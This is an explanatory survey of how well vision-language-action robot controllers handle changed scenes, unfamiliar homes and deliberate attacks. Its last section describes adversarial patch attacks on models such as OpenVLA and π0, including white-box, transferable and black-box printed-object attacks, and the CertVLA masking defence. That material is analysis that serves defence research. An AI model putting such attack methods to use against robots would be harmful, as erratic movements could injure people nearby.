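SimpleMemVLA includes recent video in its input, while most VLAs use only the current image or a fraction of a second of video. ΔWAM is a "world action model", which learns to predict how the scene will change as well as how to move. Such a model can predict most of a video correctly just by copying the background, which teaches it little about control. *ΔWAM* (2026) therefore describes a way to focus training on the parts of the future that depend on the robot. A separate video model predicts what would happen after eight slightly different versions of each demonstrated movement, and training gives extra weight to errors where these predictions differ. The reported success rate was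 87.8% with this extra weight and 79.0% without it.

ΔWAM's overall score of 87.8% does not match the rest of its column. Weighting its seven category scores by the number of tasks of each kind in LIBERO-Plus gives 82.8%, which is below π0.5's overall score. The same calculation reproduces π0.5's score to within 0.1 points. A layout score of 91.3% would bring ΔWAM's total to 87.8%, and 91.3% is its layout score on a different benchmark. The paper may contain a copying error, but its text also discusses the 58.4% layout score as a weakness, so it is unclear which number is wrong.

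Differences in training and testing also make small gaps hard to interpret. Yin and colleagues state that every policy in their comparison was trained only on standard LIBERO, so the models had seen the tasks but not the altered scenes. *Recompose and Refine Latent Reasoning Flows for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Shi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports 77.3% for its model, FlowMem, which was also trained only on standard LIBERO. The rise from 15.6% for OpenVLA to 69.6% for OpenVLA-OFT and then to 77–78% is therefore the best-supported part of the trend.

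Even under that rule, the model MemoryVLA scores 70.2% in one paper and 55.0% in the other. *ΔWAM* lists two scores for π0, 53.6% and 69.4%. The second is from a rerun, in which the camera score rose from 13.8% to 61.0%. *ΔWAM* describes its training data as "the official demonstrations", which could mean LIBERO's or the altered ones that Fei and colleagues produced. A two-point lead over π0.5 would therefore mean little, even if the total were correct.

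### Training for a known list of changes

An experiment by Fei and colleagues shows how a model can improve without becoming robust in general. They fine-tuned a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful trajectories in altered scenes. The alterations were similar but not identical to those in the test; for example, the camera angles differed by 5 degrees. Success with a changed camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%.

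The extra training data contained no changed starting poses, and the success rate on tests with changed starting poses rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. The model had mostly learned to handle the kinds of change included in its training. Similarly, adversarially trained image classifiers resist the attacks used in their training better than they resist unfamiliar ones.

SimpleMemVLA was trained only on standard LIBERO, so its gains can't come from training on the changes. But in Chollet's terms, the changes were new only to the model. Its developers knew the list of changes when they built it and could keep whichever designs scored well.

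Tests on other tasks give a better idea of how general the gains are. RoboTwin 2.0-Plus applies the same seven kinds of change to two-armed robots. According to *ΔWAM*, π0.5 scored 96.9% under changed light on LIBERO-Plus but 49.6% on RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, and its score with a changed starting pose fell from 77.5% to 27.6%. The ΔWAM model's score with a changed camera fell from 60.9% to 19.1%, although its score with a changed layout was much higher. π0.5 was also weaker on the unaltered two-armed tasks, at 78.4%, but this explains only part of its losses. A high score under changed light on one benchmark evidently doesn't mean a model can handle changed light elsewhere.

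### Measuring how large a change a robot can take

LIBERO-Plus sorts its tasks into five difficulty levels by how many of four reference models solved them, from all four at level 1 to none at level 5, rather than by how much the scene was changed. A new model's decline from level 1 to level 5 therefore shows mainly that it tends to fail on the same tasks as the older models.

In *RoboCasa-Shift*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used longer household tasks, such as washing lettuce. They changed the lighting, the external camera, the position of the robot's base or the sharpness of the image, each at three strengths fixed before testing. They compared each altered trial with an unaltered one that had the same objects, starting positions and random seed.

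Larger changes did not always do more harm. In one camera condition, 4 of 80 trials changed from success to failure and 4 from failure to success, so the success rate stayed the same. The success rate also doesn't show where trials fail. A medium camera turn and a slight blur each lowered it by about 19 percentage points, but among the trials that the change had turned into failures, 19.0% got stuck at the first stage with the turned camera and 36.4% with the blur.

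These results cover one model, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5, on the four of 16 candidate tasks it already completed at least 60% of the time. Two other models succeeded in only one and two of 40 unaltered trials, respectively, so testing their robustness would have been pointless.

### More varied training

The collapse of VLAs on LIBERO when objects move could reflect a general weakness of these models or just LIBERO's repetitive demonstrations. *MESA* (Wilcox, Chang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for the second explanation. Its training set has 7,000 demonstrations of 70 tasks, each in a different scene with several plausible targets, so a policy has to use the instruction. One test placed the target objects only on the half of the table where they had never appeared in training. π0 succeeded in 42.2% of these trials and π0.5 in 68.6%, compared with 43.1% and 62.8% on the familiar tasks.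 The two tests used different tasks. On matched tasks, most models did somewhat worse with objects in the new positions, but the drops were far smaller than those on LIBERO-PRO.

Other kinds of novelty remained difficult. π0.5 scored 55.4% with new examples of familiar objects, 46.7% with new combinations of familiar steps and 26.4% with kinds of object absent from MESA's training set. It averaged 52.0% over all five tests, the highest of any model on the single-armed tasks.

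On the two-armed tasks, Wilcox and colleagues also let OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol control the robot by calling movement commands, without any training on their demonstrations. It did worse than π0.5 on the familiar tasks (41.2% against 68.7%) but much better with new kinds of object (52.4% against 18.6%). It was poor at passing objects between hands and operating things with moving parts. The comparison is rough, because the language model had only ten trials per task instead of 50, but it suggests that recognising a new object is less of an obstacle than connecting that recognition to skilled movement.

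### From simulation to real robots

Wilcox and colleagues report that MESA ranks models in broadly the same order as RoboArena, which evaluates them on real robots. This agreement supports using simulation to choose between models, but it doesn't show that a model with a 52% success rate in simulation would also succeed 52% of the time on a real robot.

The real-robot trials in *ΔWAM* suggest that the levels can differ greatly. After fine-tuning on a task that involved moving cooking ingredients, π0.5 had an average progress score, which gives credit for partial completion, of 0.73 under normal conditions. Under green light its score fell to 0.10, although it had handled 96.9% of the light changes in LIBERO-Plus. ΔWAM's score fell only from 0.63 to 0.60. Each score is an average of only three trials, so the exact values are unreliable, but the drop for π0.5 is large. π0.5's developers have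 also tested it in real homes, where light, layout and objects all change at once.

Combined changes are likely to be harder than one would expect from a robot's scores on each change alone. When Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT in simulation with two changes at once, it generally did worse than if the changes had acted independently. They drew the changes from fixed ranges, but an opponent could search for the combination that a particular robot handles worst.

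## Household robots in homes they have never seen

Real homes are a harder test for a robot than simulations that change one thing at a time. Physical Intelligence (π0.5 and π0.7), Sunday (ACT-2) and Figure (Helix 2.5) have published trials in homes that were not in the training data. Success rates range from 56% for whole chores to 99.1% for folding single garments. The companies ran and graded the trials themselves, and their definitions of success differ too much for the percentages to be directly comparable.

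### A hundred training homes

Before 2025, most impressive robot demonstrations took place where engineers had collected the training data, or somewhere very similar. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) describes trials in which a wheeled robot cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never seen, with objects that were also new to it. The robot used skills it already had, because the company's aim was to carry existing skills into new places.

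π0.5 works in two stages. When a user asks it to "clean the bedroom", it first produces a short text that names the next step, such as "pick up the pillow". It then treats that text as an instruction and produces one second of arm movements, using the same noise-removal method as π0. This division lets the model learn from data that contain no robot movements. A picture of an unmade bed with the label "pick up the pillow" teaches it what to do next, even though nobody in the picture is moving a pillow.

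The training data came from several sources:

- about 400 hours of demonstrations on the kind of mobile robot used in the tests
- demonstrations by stationary robot arms that the company had placed in many other homes
- demonstrations by other kinds of robot, in less varied places
- captioned pictures, questions about pictures and object-detection exercises from the web
- recordings of people talking a robot through a chore step by step.

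Physical Intelligence then varied the number of homes in the mobile robot's training data while keeping the other data sources. Performance rose steadily with the number of homes. At about 100 homes, it came close to that of a comparison model that had also trained in the test homes. That model's performance is a rough estimate of how well the robot would do in familiar homes, so most of the disadvantage of working in a new home had gone by that point. The company admits that π0.5 still often makes ordinary mistakes, such as choosing the wrong step or moving badly.

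A hundred homes is surprisingly few given how much homes differ, but the other sources had probably already supplied much of the variety. To measure what each source contributed, the company retrained the model with one source left out at a time. It tested the retrained models on full cleaning tasks and on putting a named, unfamiliar object into a drawer. All figures are percentages.

| Training data | Cleaning: followed the instruction | Cleaning: success | Unfamiliar objects: followed the instruction | Unfamiliar objects: success |
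|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 86 | 83 | 94 | 94 |
| No web data | 86 | 82 | 80 | 74 |
| No other kinds of robot | 74 | 67 | 67 | 49 |
| No stationary arms in many homes | 66 | 57 | 33 | 31 |

Success here is averaged over subtasks, so a robot that puts away eight of ten objects scores 80%. The full model probably scores higher on unfamiliar objects than on cleaning because moving one object to a drawer is simpler.

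Data from the stationary arms mattered most. Without it, the robot followed only 33% of instructions about unfamiliar objects instead of 94%, even though it had still trained on all the mobile robot's homes. It succeeded at 31%, so it could usually move an object once it had gone for the right one. The stationary arms' data therefore mainly helped the robot identify which object the instruction meant. Web data made almost no difference to ordinary cleaning but a large difference with unfamiliar objects. This would make sense if web pictures teach the model the names of things that no robot in the data has handled.

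Success in new homes does not rule out failure under a single unusual condition, as π0.5's collapse under green light suggests.

### Learning from bad demonstrations

Varied demonstrations are hard to collect without also collecting poor ones. If some people fold a shirt slowly and neatly while others rush and make mistakes, a model trained on all their demonstrations may learn an average that matches none of them and works badly. Engineers therefore often discard the weaker demonstrations, which reduces variety.

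Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, kept the weaker demonstrations and labelled them. π0.7 is Physical Intelligence's successor to π0.5, published in April 2026. Each training example comes with a prompt that can include:

1. the task and the next step
2. how long the whole attempt took, how good it was on a scale from 1 to 5, and whether the robot is making a mistake at this moment
3. up to three goal images, which show what the robot's cameras should see shortly afterwards
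4. whether the commands control the robot's joints or the position of its hand.

Training randomly omits parts of the prompt, so the model can work with whatever parts it gets. The model has learned what failure looks like, but at run time its prompt always specifies the best work in the data, with quality 5, no mistakes and a fast attempt.

A separate image generator, trained on web pictures and videos, produces the goal images. Each image shows how the scene should look once the current step is complete, and the generator makes a new one whenever the step changes or four seconds have passed. The images can show details that an instruction omits, such as where the robot should grip the handle when told to "open the fridge door."

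Two experiments tested the ideas behind this design. In one, Ai and colleagues trained models on the best 30%, 50% and 80% of their laundry data, and on all of it. With the quality labels, performance kept improving as they added lower-quality data, but without the labels, more data could make the model worse.

In the other experiment, the researchers removed either the 20% of their data with the most varied tasks or a random 20%, then tested the models on simple tasks for which nobody had collected data. Only removing the varied data substantially hurt performance. This isolates the effect of variety from that of quantity, at least for one company's robots and for new tasks rather than new homes, whereas the image-classifier results had only made variety the more likely explanation.

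### New tasks and an unfamiliar body

Ai and colleagues ran the home trials in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were absent from training. They gave the robot 14 sequences of three to six instructions, including tidying, handling furniture and wiping up spills. π0.7 followed a much larger share of the instructions than π0.5 did. This measure gives credit for partial completion, and 14 sequences are too few for a precise estimate.

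Further experiments tested new tasks. In the training data, robots that cleared tables always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. Ai and colleagues asked π0.7 to do the opposite, and it did significantly better than earlier models, which tended to repeat the usual routine. Controllers trained on LIBERO had failed in the same way when researchers changed the instruction but not the scene. π0.7 could also move food from a microwave back to a fridge, the reverse of what it had been trained to do, but it needed the goal images to do this.

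The robot could not cook a sweet potato in an air fryer on request, a job that could take up to five minutes. No robot in the training data had done this task, though similar appliances appeared in human videos and in other groups' datasets. But a person could talk the robot through it with instructions such as "open the air fryer". The researchers then used these coaching sessions to train the part of the system that chooses the next step, after which the robot did about as well alone as it had with a coach. Nobody had to demonstrate the movements, which had transferred to the new task, but a person had to supply the plan.

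π0.7 also transferred a skill to a new robot. It folded shirts with a pair of UR5e industrial arms in 80% of trials, although Physical Intelligence had no folding data from the UR5e and had collected most of its folding data with smaller, lighter arms. π0.7 gripped the cloth from directly above, whereas the people who had demonstrated folding on the small arms often tilted the gripper.

For comparison, ten of the company's most experienced operators steered the UR5e by remote control. They had never folded a shirt with it and had no time to practise. They succeeded in 80.6% of their trials. When partial completion counted, they scored 90.9% and π0.7 scored 85.6%. With 30 human trials, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way, so the model could be somewhat better or worse than the operators. The shirts also started flat on the table, while shirts in a laundry basket are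 rarely flat.

Ai and colleagues report that success rates often exceed 90% on tasks from the training data but fall to between 60% and 80% on new tasks, or on familiar tasks with a robot that has never done them. They also doubt whether they can tell which tasks are new, because their dataset is so large that a related skill may appear in it under another label or as an incidental part of another task. They consider recombining familiar skills the essence of this kind of generalization. That may satisfy someone who only wants a task done, but it makes success on the next new task hard to predict, because success depends on which skills the data happen to contain.

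### One chore at 99%

Sunday concentrated on one chore, folding garments, with Memo, a two-armed robot on a wheeled base. Memo had earlier cleared dining tables in Airbnb homes that were new to it, using a previous model, ACT-1. Sunday's *ACT-2 Preview* (2026) reports that the robot succeeded in 778 of 785 attempts (99.1%) to fold a garment in unfamiliar homes. The rooms, beds and garments were new, but the robot had been trained extensively on folding. Sunday used one fixed version of the model throughout and did not use data from the test homes to train or select it.

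An attempt counted as a success if the robot folded the garment and put it on the stack without help. Sunday graded neatness separately, starting from five stars and subtracting one for each kind of flaw, such as edges more than two inches out of line. The success rate would have been about 97% if only folds with four or five stars had counted, and 73% if only flawless folds had.

The test covered nine types of garment in sizes from XXS to 8XL but excluded socks, bras and underwear. It included 312 attempts on T-shirts but only 19 on blouses and seven on sleeveless tops. If the attempts were independent, the 95% interval for the overall rate runs from 98.2% to 99.6%. Sunday does not give the number of homes, and the uncertainty is larger if most attempts took place in a few bedrooms. Its videos also show people disturbing the robot mid-fold, and one video is labelled "adversarial perturbation",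 but Sunday reports no success rate for disturbed folds.

In its most informative experiment, Sunday measured how transfer depends on the amount of pretraining data. The company pretrained models on different shares of its recordings of people doing household tasks, then gave each model the same further training in the company's own rooms. It tested the models in those familiar settings and with new rooms, objects and arrangements. The gap between the two success rates is $R_Q(f)-R_P(f)$, the error in new settings minus the error in familiar ones.

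| Share of pretraining data used | Success in new settings | Success in familiar settings | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 96% | 82 |
| 12% | 90% | 100% | 10 |
| 25% | 92% | 100% | 8 |
| 50% | 96% | 100% | 4 |
| All | 100% | 100% | none |

Without pretraining, the robot was nearly perfect in the company's rooms but failed six times out of seven elsewhere. An engineer who tested it only in those rooms would have had no warning of this, like the team that chose Controller A. Using an eighth of the pretraining data removed most of the gap between the company's rooms and other places. The gap in the last row may not be exactly zero, because each rate comes from 50 trials, and a robot with a true success rate of 93% could still succeed 50 times in a row by chance.

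The kind of data mattered as well. In a separate comparison, Sunday pretrained on only part of the data, chosen either at random or for quality. Using the best eighth led to a success rate of 75.6%, compared with 64.1% for a random half. Sunday does not define quality here, so outsiders can't tell whether the better data were cleaner, more varied or more relevant to laundry.

Sunday also claims that ACT-2 can learn a new behaviour from one example. Sunday gave each of four copies of the pretrained model a single demonstration of a different folding technique, and each copy then used its technique on a garment that was not in the demonstrations. This is impressive for so little data, but all four techniques were ways of folding clothes, so the experiment does not show that one demonstration would teach the robot a different kind of task, such as loading a dishwasher.

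According to humanoid.guide's *Sunday declares laundry “solved”* (2026), Sunday collected its data by sending special gloves to more than 2,000 paid contributors in about 500 homes. In Chollet's terms, an ordinary bedroom was therefore new to the robot but hardly new to its developers. The article praises how much detail Sunday published but calls the result "self-graded homework", because Sunday chose the homes and the chore and did all the measuring.

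### Three chores in 30 homes

Figure makes humanoid robots, and its trial covered more of what a household might want. It rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area, as 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* reported, and published the results on 17 September 2026. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) gives the rules for each chore:

- **Tidying a living room:** the robot had to put 13 to 15 scattered toys into a basket, with at most one minute per toy.
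- **Folding towels:** the four corners of each towel had to end up within an inch of each other, with at most three minutes per towel.
- **Making a bed:** the pillows and both upper corners of the duvet had to reach the top third of the bed, with the fabric smooth and at most one minute for each pillow and each side.

A trial succeeded only if the robot finished the whole chore, and any human intervention for safety counted as a failure. For each chore, Figure used the same version of the model in all 30 homes. It had set aside the test toys, towels and bedding, and an AI model and human reviewers checked that none of them appeared in the training data for the chores. The sofas, beds and folding surfaces belonged to the homes.

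Figure calls these trials zero-shot, but only the homes and objects were new. The robots had already trained on the three chores elsewhere, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. The trials were still harder than what Figure's previous model, Helix 02, had done, because Helix 02 relied on data from the places where it would work.

Helix 2.5 completed 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, according to Bernard (2026), in *Ce robot a fait le ménage dans des dizaines de maison*. If the trials were independent, the 95% interval is

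$$0.564\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.564\times0.436}{420}}=0.564\pm0.047,$$

or about 52% to 61%. But trials in one home have a lot in common. A narrow gap beside the bed could spoil every attempt to make it. If each home had $m$ trials and the correlation between two trials in the same home is $\rho$, the margin of error grows by a factor of

$$\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

With 14 trials per home and a correlation of 0.1, the interval widens by a factor of about 1.5, to between 49% and 64%. If every trial in a home had the same outcome, 420 trials would provide no more information than 30. Adding homes is therefore usually more useful than adding trials in the same homes when the claim is about unfamiliar homes.

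The robot was also slow. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes a video in which the robot folded four towels almost without error but took more than five minutes. In another video, it failed to grasp the last item on the floor, changed its angle and tried again.

### Where the gain came from

Figure attributes most of the result to Index, its collection of recordings of people going about everyday activities. To test this, it trained two models on identical data for the three chores. One started from random weights, while the other had first been through pretraining on Index. The design of the network, the training settings and the tests were the same, and the graders worked blind. The model without pretraining succeeded in about 9% of trials, compared with 56% for the model with it. (Леви, in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*, gives 8.3%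 instead of 9%, which does not affect the conclusion.)

The experiment cleanly compares pretraining on human behaviour with no pretraining at all, but most developers would not start from random weights. Helix 02 started from a vision-language model, which could already recognise towels and beds. The experiment doesn't show how much Index adds to such a model, and some of the gain from 9% to 56% may come from general visual knowledge that web pictures could also have supplied. A more relevant sign of progress is that, according to 智东西, Helix 2.5 needed only half as much chore-specific data as Helix 02.

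Figure also claims to have measured a "scaling law", a regular relation between the amount of human data and the robot's performance. According to the headline of 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), others in the industry say the model does not generalize at all. That is hard to reconcile with 237 completed chores in unfamiliar homes, unless the critics mean generalization to new chores, which Figure did not test. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that the results have not been independently peer reviewed, and Figure cautions that it has not solved general humanoid robotics.

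### Learning from people

All three companies now train partly on human behaviour, because it is far cheaper to record than robot behaviour. π0.5's training data included about 400 hours from its own kind of mobile robot. According to Леви, Index grows by about 35 minutes of video per second, or roughly 50,000 hours a day. More than 86,000 people contribute each week with a phone app or a wearable camera. Figure's *Introducing Index* explains that the company first tried to buy such data, but suppliers could not provide enough volume or variety.

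A robot can't simply copy a video of a person, because the video contains no motor commands and a human hand can do things that a two-fingered gripper can't. This is much less of a problem for navigation, since a robot can usually follow a path that a person has walked through a room. In *Project Go-Big*, Figure claimed that its robots had learned to navigate cluttered spaces from human video alone.

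Physical Intelligence teaches its model to handle objects from videos of people by treating the person as another kind of robot. Software tracks the person's hands in three dimensions, and the model learns to predict their path as it does a gripper's. In one experiment, the robot data covered putting eggs into cartons, but only the human videos showed how to sort them by colour. The videos helped the robot sort eggs only if the model had already trained on varied robot data.

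To find the reason, Physical Intelligence compared the model's internal signals for human videos with those for robot recordings. With little or no pretraining, the two sets of signals were very different. As the robot data became larger and more varied, they increasingly overlapped. The human videos stayed the same, so the change must have come from the robot data. Human videos could also prepare a robot for a particular home, because a person can film the kitchen long before the robot arrives. The home would then not be entirely unfamiliar to the robot, though that might not matter to its owner.

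The companies disagree about which data to train on first. Physical Intelligence found that varied robot data had to come first. Figure and Sunday pretrain on human behaviour, then add a smaller amount of chore-specific data. Both approaches appear to work, but nobody has compared them on the same robot in the same homes, and differences in hardware could easily obscure which one works better.

### One reliable skill or several unreliable ones

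Sunday argues that a robot that is 60% reliable at every task may be less useful than one that does a few valuable tasks reliably. Comparing Sunday's 99.1% success rate with Figure's 56% doesn't test this claim well, because the companies defined trials differently. Sunday counted each garment as a trial, while Figure counted a whole room, bed or set of towels, and a single dropped toy could make a trial a failure.

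A rough conversion puts the success rates on the same scale. It assumes that a chore has 14 items, that the robot succeeds or fails at each one independently, and that Helix 2.5's success rate for tidying living rooms equals its overall rate. π0.5's success rate for cleaning is an average over subtasks, so it belongs in the column for single items.

| Model | Success per item | Success on all 14 items |
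|---|---|---|
| ACT-2 | 99.1% (reported) | 88% |
| Helix 2.5 | 96% | 56% (reported) |
| π0.5 | 83% (reported) | 7% |

ACT-2 would fail on about one in eight whole baskets of laundry. Per item, Helix 2.5 would fail 4% of the time and ACT-2 0.9%, a much smaller gap than the headline numbers suggest. If the basket held only four items, like the towels in the video, Helix 2.5's failure rate per item would be 13%. The number for π0.5 is probably too harsh, because its chores were often shorter and failures tend to cluster in difficult homes, leaving more of the other homes free of failure. Figure's rule for towels was also stricter than Sunday's rule for stacking a garment.

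Sunday's argument still holds for a household that wants its laundry folded. Suppose a success saves the owner $s$ minutes and a failure costs $c$ minutes of putting things right. With success rate $p$, the robot saves time on average only if

$$\frac{c}{s}<\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

For Helix 2.5 the right-hand side is 1.3. If a tidy living room saves ten minutes, a failure can waste no more than 13, and one broken lamp would cancel out many successes. For ACT-2 the right-hand side is 111, so an occasional serious mistake is tolerable. Speed also matters, and Epoch AI assesses robots on it alongside reliability, cost and transfer. ACT-2 is slow, averaging 2 minutes and 19 seconds per garment, or about 46 minutes for a load of 20, but that hardly matters if nobody has to watch.

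The ranking changes if the robots are judged on how general their competence is. ACT-2's result covers one activity beside a bed. Helix 2.5 had to walk around a home, search for objects and handle both toys and cloth, though it used a separately trained policy for each chore. π0.7 is a single model that succeeded 60% to 80% of the time on tasks nobody had deliberately trained it to do. None of the companies has shown 99% reliability on a task that was itself new to the robot.

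Sunday expects each mastered chore to make the next one easier. It has shown Memo vacuuming, sorting toys, closing zips and making coffee, but it has not tested these skills to the same standard as folding. Learning one chore at a time could eventually lead to a general household robot if the second chore needs far less new data than laundry did, but if each chore needs about as much as the last, Sunday will have a growing list of specialised skills. The company plans to place Memo with families in autumn 2026, and those families will choose the laundry it folds.

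## Deliberate attacks on robot controllers

Nobody arranged the rooms in the home trials to make the robots fail, but researchers have also attacked robot controllers on purpose, usually by putting a printed pattern where the camera can see it. In simulation, such a pattern can cut a controller's success rate from 76.5% to zero, while a patch of random noise lowers the same controller's rate by only about five percentage points.

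### From altered pictures to altered objects

Changing pixel values requires access to the image itself. In a street or a kitchen, an attacker can usually change only what is in front of the camera, and the angle, distance and lighting vary. According to *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), one team argued in 2017 that attacks would not easily keep working under such variation, but others soon built attacks that did.

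*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017) reports that black and white stickers on a real stop sign caused a classifier to mistake it for the attackers' chosen sign in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving vehicle. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) presents 3D-printed objects that fooled classifiers from many viewpoints. The best known is a turtle that a classifier mistook for a rifle from most angles, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes.

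To make such an object, the attacker looks for one texture $\delta$ that causes errors on average over many scenes $x$ and random views $T$. The worst-case error $R_{\text{adv}}$ instead lets the opponent choose a new alteration for every image. If both attackers work within the same limits, the printed object can't do better:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,T}\big[\ell(f(T(x,\delta)),y)\big]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_{x,T}\Big[\max_{\delta}\ \ell(f(T(x,\delta)),y)\Big].$$

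A model that survives a printed pattern may therefore still fail against someone who can tamper with each image.

A reply to the work on altered stop signs, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), tested detectors, which have to find a sign within a whole scene. The stickers did not fool them, so the altered signs did not show that cars would drive through junctions. *Adversarial camera stickers* adds that these attackers had to alter each target object, and that people could see the alteration. Attackers of robots no longer have to alter the target, because one pattern elsewhere in the scene can disrupt many tasks.

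### A patch in the camera's view

In *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) attacked OpenVLA with a small coloured square. They had the model's weights, so they could calculate which colours would push its movements furthest from the correct ones. In the LIBERO simulator, they placed the square where it hid neither the objects nor the robot. The strongest version reduced the success rate to zero on all four task suites, although they had made it using only the model for one of them.

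They also tested a patch on a real arm in 100 trials of grasping, placing and manipulating objects, and report an attack success rate of just over 43%. Elsewhere the paper calls this figure a rise in the failure rate, so it is unclear whether it includes trials that would have failed anyway. The robot's movements became erratic and could injure someone nearby. One type of patch held a chosen part of the movement near zero, but none made the robot carry out a different task chosen by the attacker.

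The attack in *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) needs less information. The attacker knows only the weights of the parts that turn images and words into lists of numbers, and looks for a patch that changes the image's numbers as much as possible. Each patch covers about 5% of the image. The table gives average success rates on LIBERO in per cent.

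| Model | Study | No patch | Random patch | Adversarial patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Wang and colleagues | 76.5 | 71.7 | 0 |
| OpenVLA | Xu and colleagues | 74.7 | 53.3 | 0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Xu and colleagues | 97.2 | 85.7 | 35.2 |
| π0 | Xu and colleagues | 85.4 | 80.6 | 53.9 |

The random patch shows how much harm comes from having something odd in the picture. π0 lost 5 points with the random patch and 31 with the adversarial one, so about 27 points of the loss came from the deliberate choice of pattern. The harm from random patches varies between studies, perhaps because the patches were in different places. But even in the study where they did more harm, OpenVLA completed over half its tasks with a random patch and none with an adversarial one. An engineer who tested only with random patches would have underestimated the harm an attack could do.

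OpenVLA-OFT and π0 also use a wrist camera, and Xu and colleagues gave each camera its own patch. Separate patches are harder to arrange in a real room than a single sticker on a table.

In both studies, many of the patches looked like parts of a robot arm. Xu and colleagues suspect that the image networks rely too heavily on the arm's appearance, because an arm appears in nearly every training picture. π0 was trained with wrist-camera pictures from the start and resisted the attacks best, which fits this explanation. But π0 differs from OpenVLA in many other ways, so the comparison can't establish why it resisted better. If the explanation is right, more varied training would help robots resist attacks as well as work in new homes.

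### Attacking a model the attacker has never seen

A real attacker may not know which model a robot runs. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, designed a patch using only OpenVLA and tried it on other models in simulation. It cut the success rate of a version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on all four LIBERO suites from 98.25% to 5.75%, whereas Wang and colleagues' patches had left it at 41% or more. The success rate of versions trained on a single suite fell from 97% to 43.5%.

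The same method reduced π0's success only from 92% to 86%, about the same loss as random noise caused in Xu and colleagues' tests. OpenVLA-OFT is a modified OpenVLA, whereas π0 has a different design and different training data. The patch therefore transfers well within a family of models, but its effect on π0 may be mostly what any odd square in the image would cause.

The paper also lists "physical" results, which come from patches made with real-world training data but tested in the simulator. These patches were weaker, leaving the all-suite version of OpenVLA-OFT with a 40.25% success rate.

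### A ball on the table

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, attacked the VLAs π0 and RDT without using their weights. They observed only the models' behaviour in a simulator, and used about a week of computation on one data-centre chip to find a texture for a ball with a 3 cm radius.

The ball lowered π0's success rate from 75.1% to 36.4% in tidy simulated scenes, a loss of about half. In scenes with random lighting, materials and clutter, the rate fell from 35.4% to 1.9%, a loss of about 95%. Image classifiers also did worse when an attack was combined with an unfamiliar scene, and a real home would often involve both.

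The researchers then printed the ball and put it in front of a real two-armed robot. Across five tasks, π0's success rate fell from 60.2% to 28.4% and RDT's from 43.2% to 17.6%. In each of the ten combinations of task and model, the real drop was 79% to 84% of the simulated one. That range is unusually narrow for physical trials, and the paper does not report how many trials each rate is based on, so the exact values deserve caution.

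The researchers did not test a plain ball, but their simulations are a partial substitute. The full attack, which optimised the texture for several aims at once, lowered π0's performance by 40 points in tidy scenes. The weakest version optimised for a single aim lowered it by 12 points. If a plain ball does no more harm than that, at least 28 of the 40 points came from the pattern. The researchers did not test the ball on a model that wasn't used to design it, nor did they try a defence.

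### What the defences achieved

Wang and colleagues tested their attack against four existing defences, and it got past most of them. Xu and colleagues instead retrained OpenVLA's image network on patched images so that it would represent a patched scene the same way as a clean one. All figures here are average failure rates on LIBERO, in per cent.

| Condition | Before retraining | After retraining |
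|---|---|---|
| No patch | 25.3 | 26.8 |
| Random patch | 46.7 | 27.2 |
| Patch of the kind used in retraining | 100 | 65.8 |
| Strongest patch from Wang and colleagues | 97.4 | 78.3 |

Retraining almost eliminated the harm from random patches, but adversarial patches still made the robot fail most of the time. The defence was weakest against an attack not used in the retraining, as with KataGo and the image classifiers.

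A defence can avoid this problem if it doesn't depend on the pattern at all. Lu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *CertVLA*, do this by hiding parts of the image:

1. Cover one region of the image with a mask and calculate the robot's next movements.
2. Keep that mask, add a second one, and calculate again. Repeat this with the second mask in every position on a fixed grid.
3. If the movements stay nearly the same throughout, carry out the ones from step 1. Otherwise, start again with the first mask somewhere else.

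The grid is fine enough that, wherever the patch is, one position of the second mask hides it completely. The accepted movements must therefore be close to some that the model calculated without seeing the patch. This guarantee holds for any pattern on the patch, as long as the patch fits inside a square of fixed size in each camera's image. A wrist camera that moves close to a patch could make it appear larger than that square.

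The guarantee covers the robot's movements but not its success at the task, because a model with part of its view hidden can still make a mistake. Certification also adds computation. With 64 mask positions, one of the settings the researchers tested, certifying a single decision takes at least 66 runs of the model instead of one.

In simulation, π0.5 with this defence completed 90.75% of tasks under patch attacks, and 76.5% with every decision certified. On a real arm, π0.5 succeeded in nine of ten trials without a patch, four of ten with a patch, and six of ten with a patch and the defence. Three of those six successes had every decision certified. The difference between four and six successes could easily be chance. The calibration also allowed up to half of unattacked runs to include uncertified decisions, so the method is still far from reliable enough for household use.

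### Which jobs need protection from attackers

These experiments show that opponents can make robots fail, but not how often anyone would try. Suppose a robot fails at a share $p$ of its ordinary jobs and a share $r$ of the jobs that someone attacks. If attackers interfere with a share $q$ of all jobs, the overall failure rate is

$$(1-q)\,p+q\,r.$$

Sunday's laundry robot failed on 0.9% of garments. If an attack that always worked targeted one garment in 10,000, the failure rate would rise by about 0.01 percentage points. Attackers would have to interfere with nearly 1% of garments to cause as many failures as ordinary mistakes do. Someone already in the bedroom could also damage the laundry more easily without attacking the robot. For a robot like this, engineers should focus on ordinary reliability.

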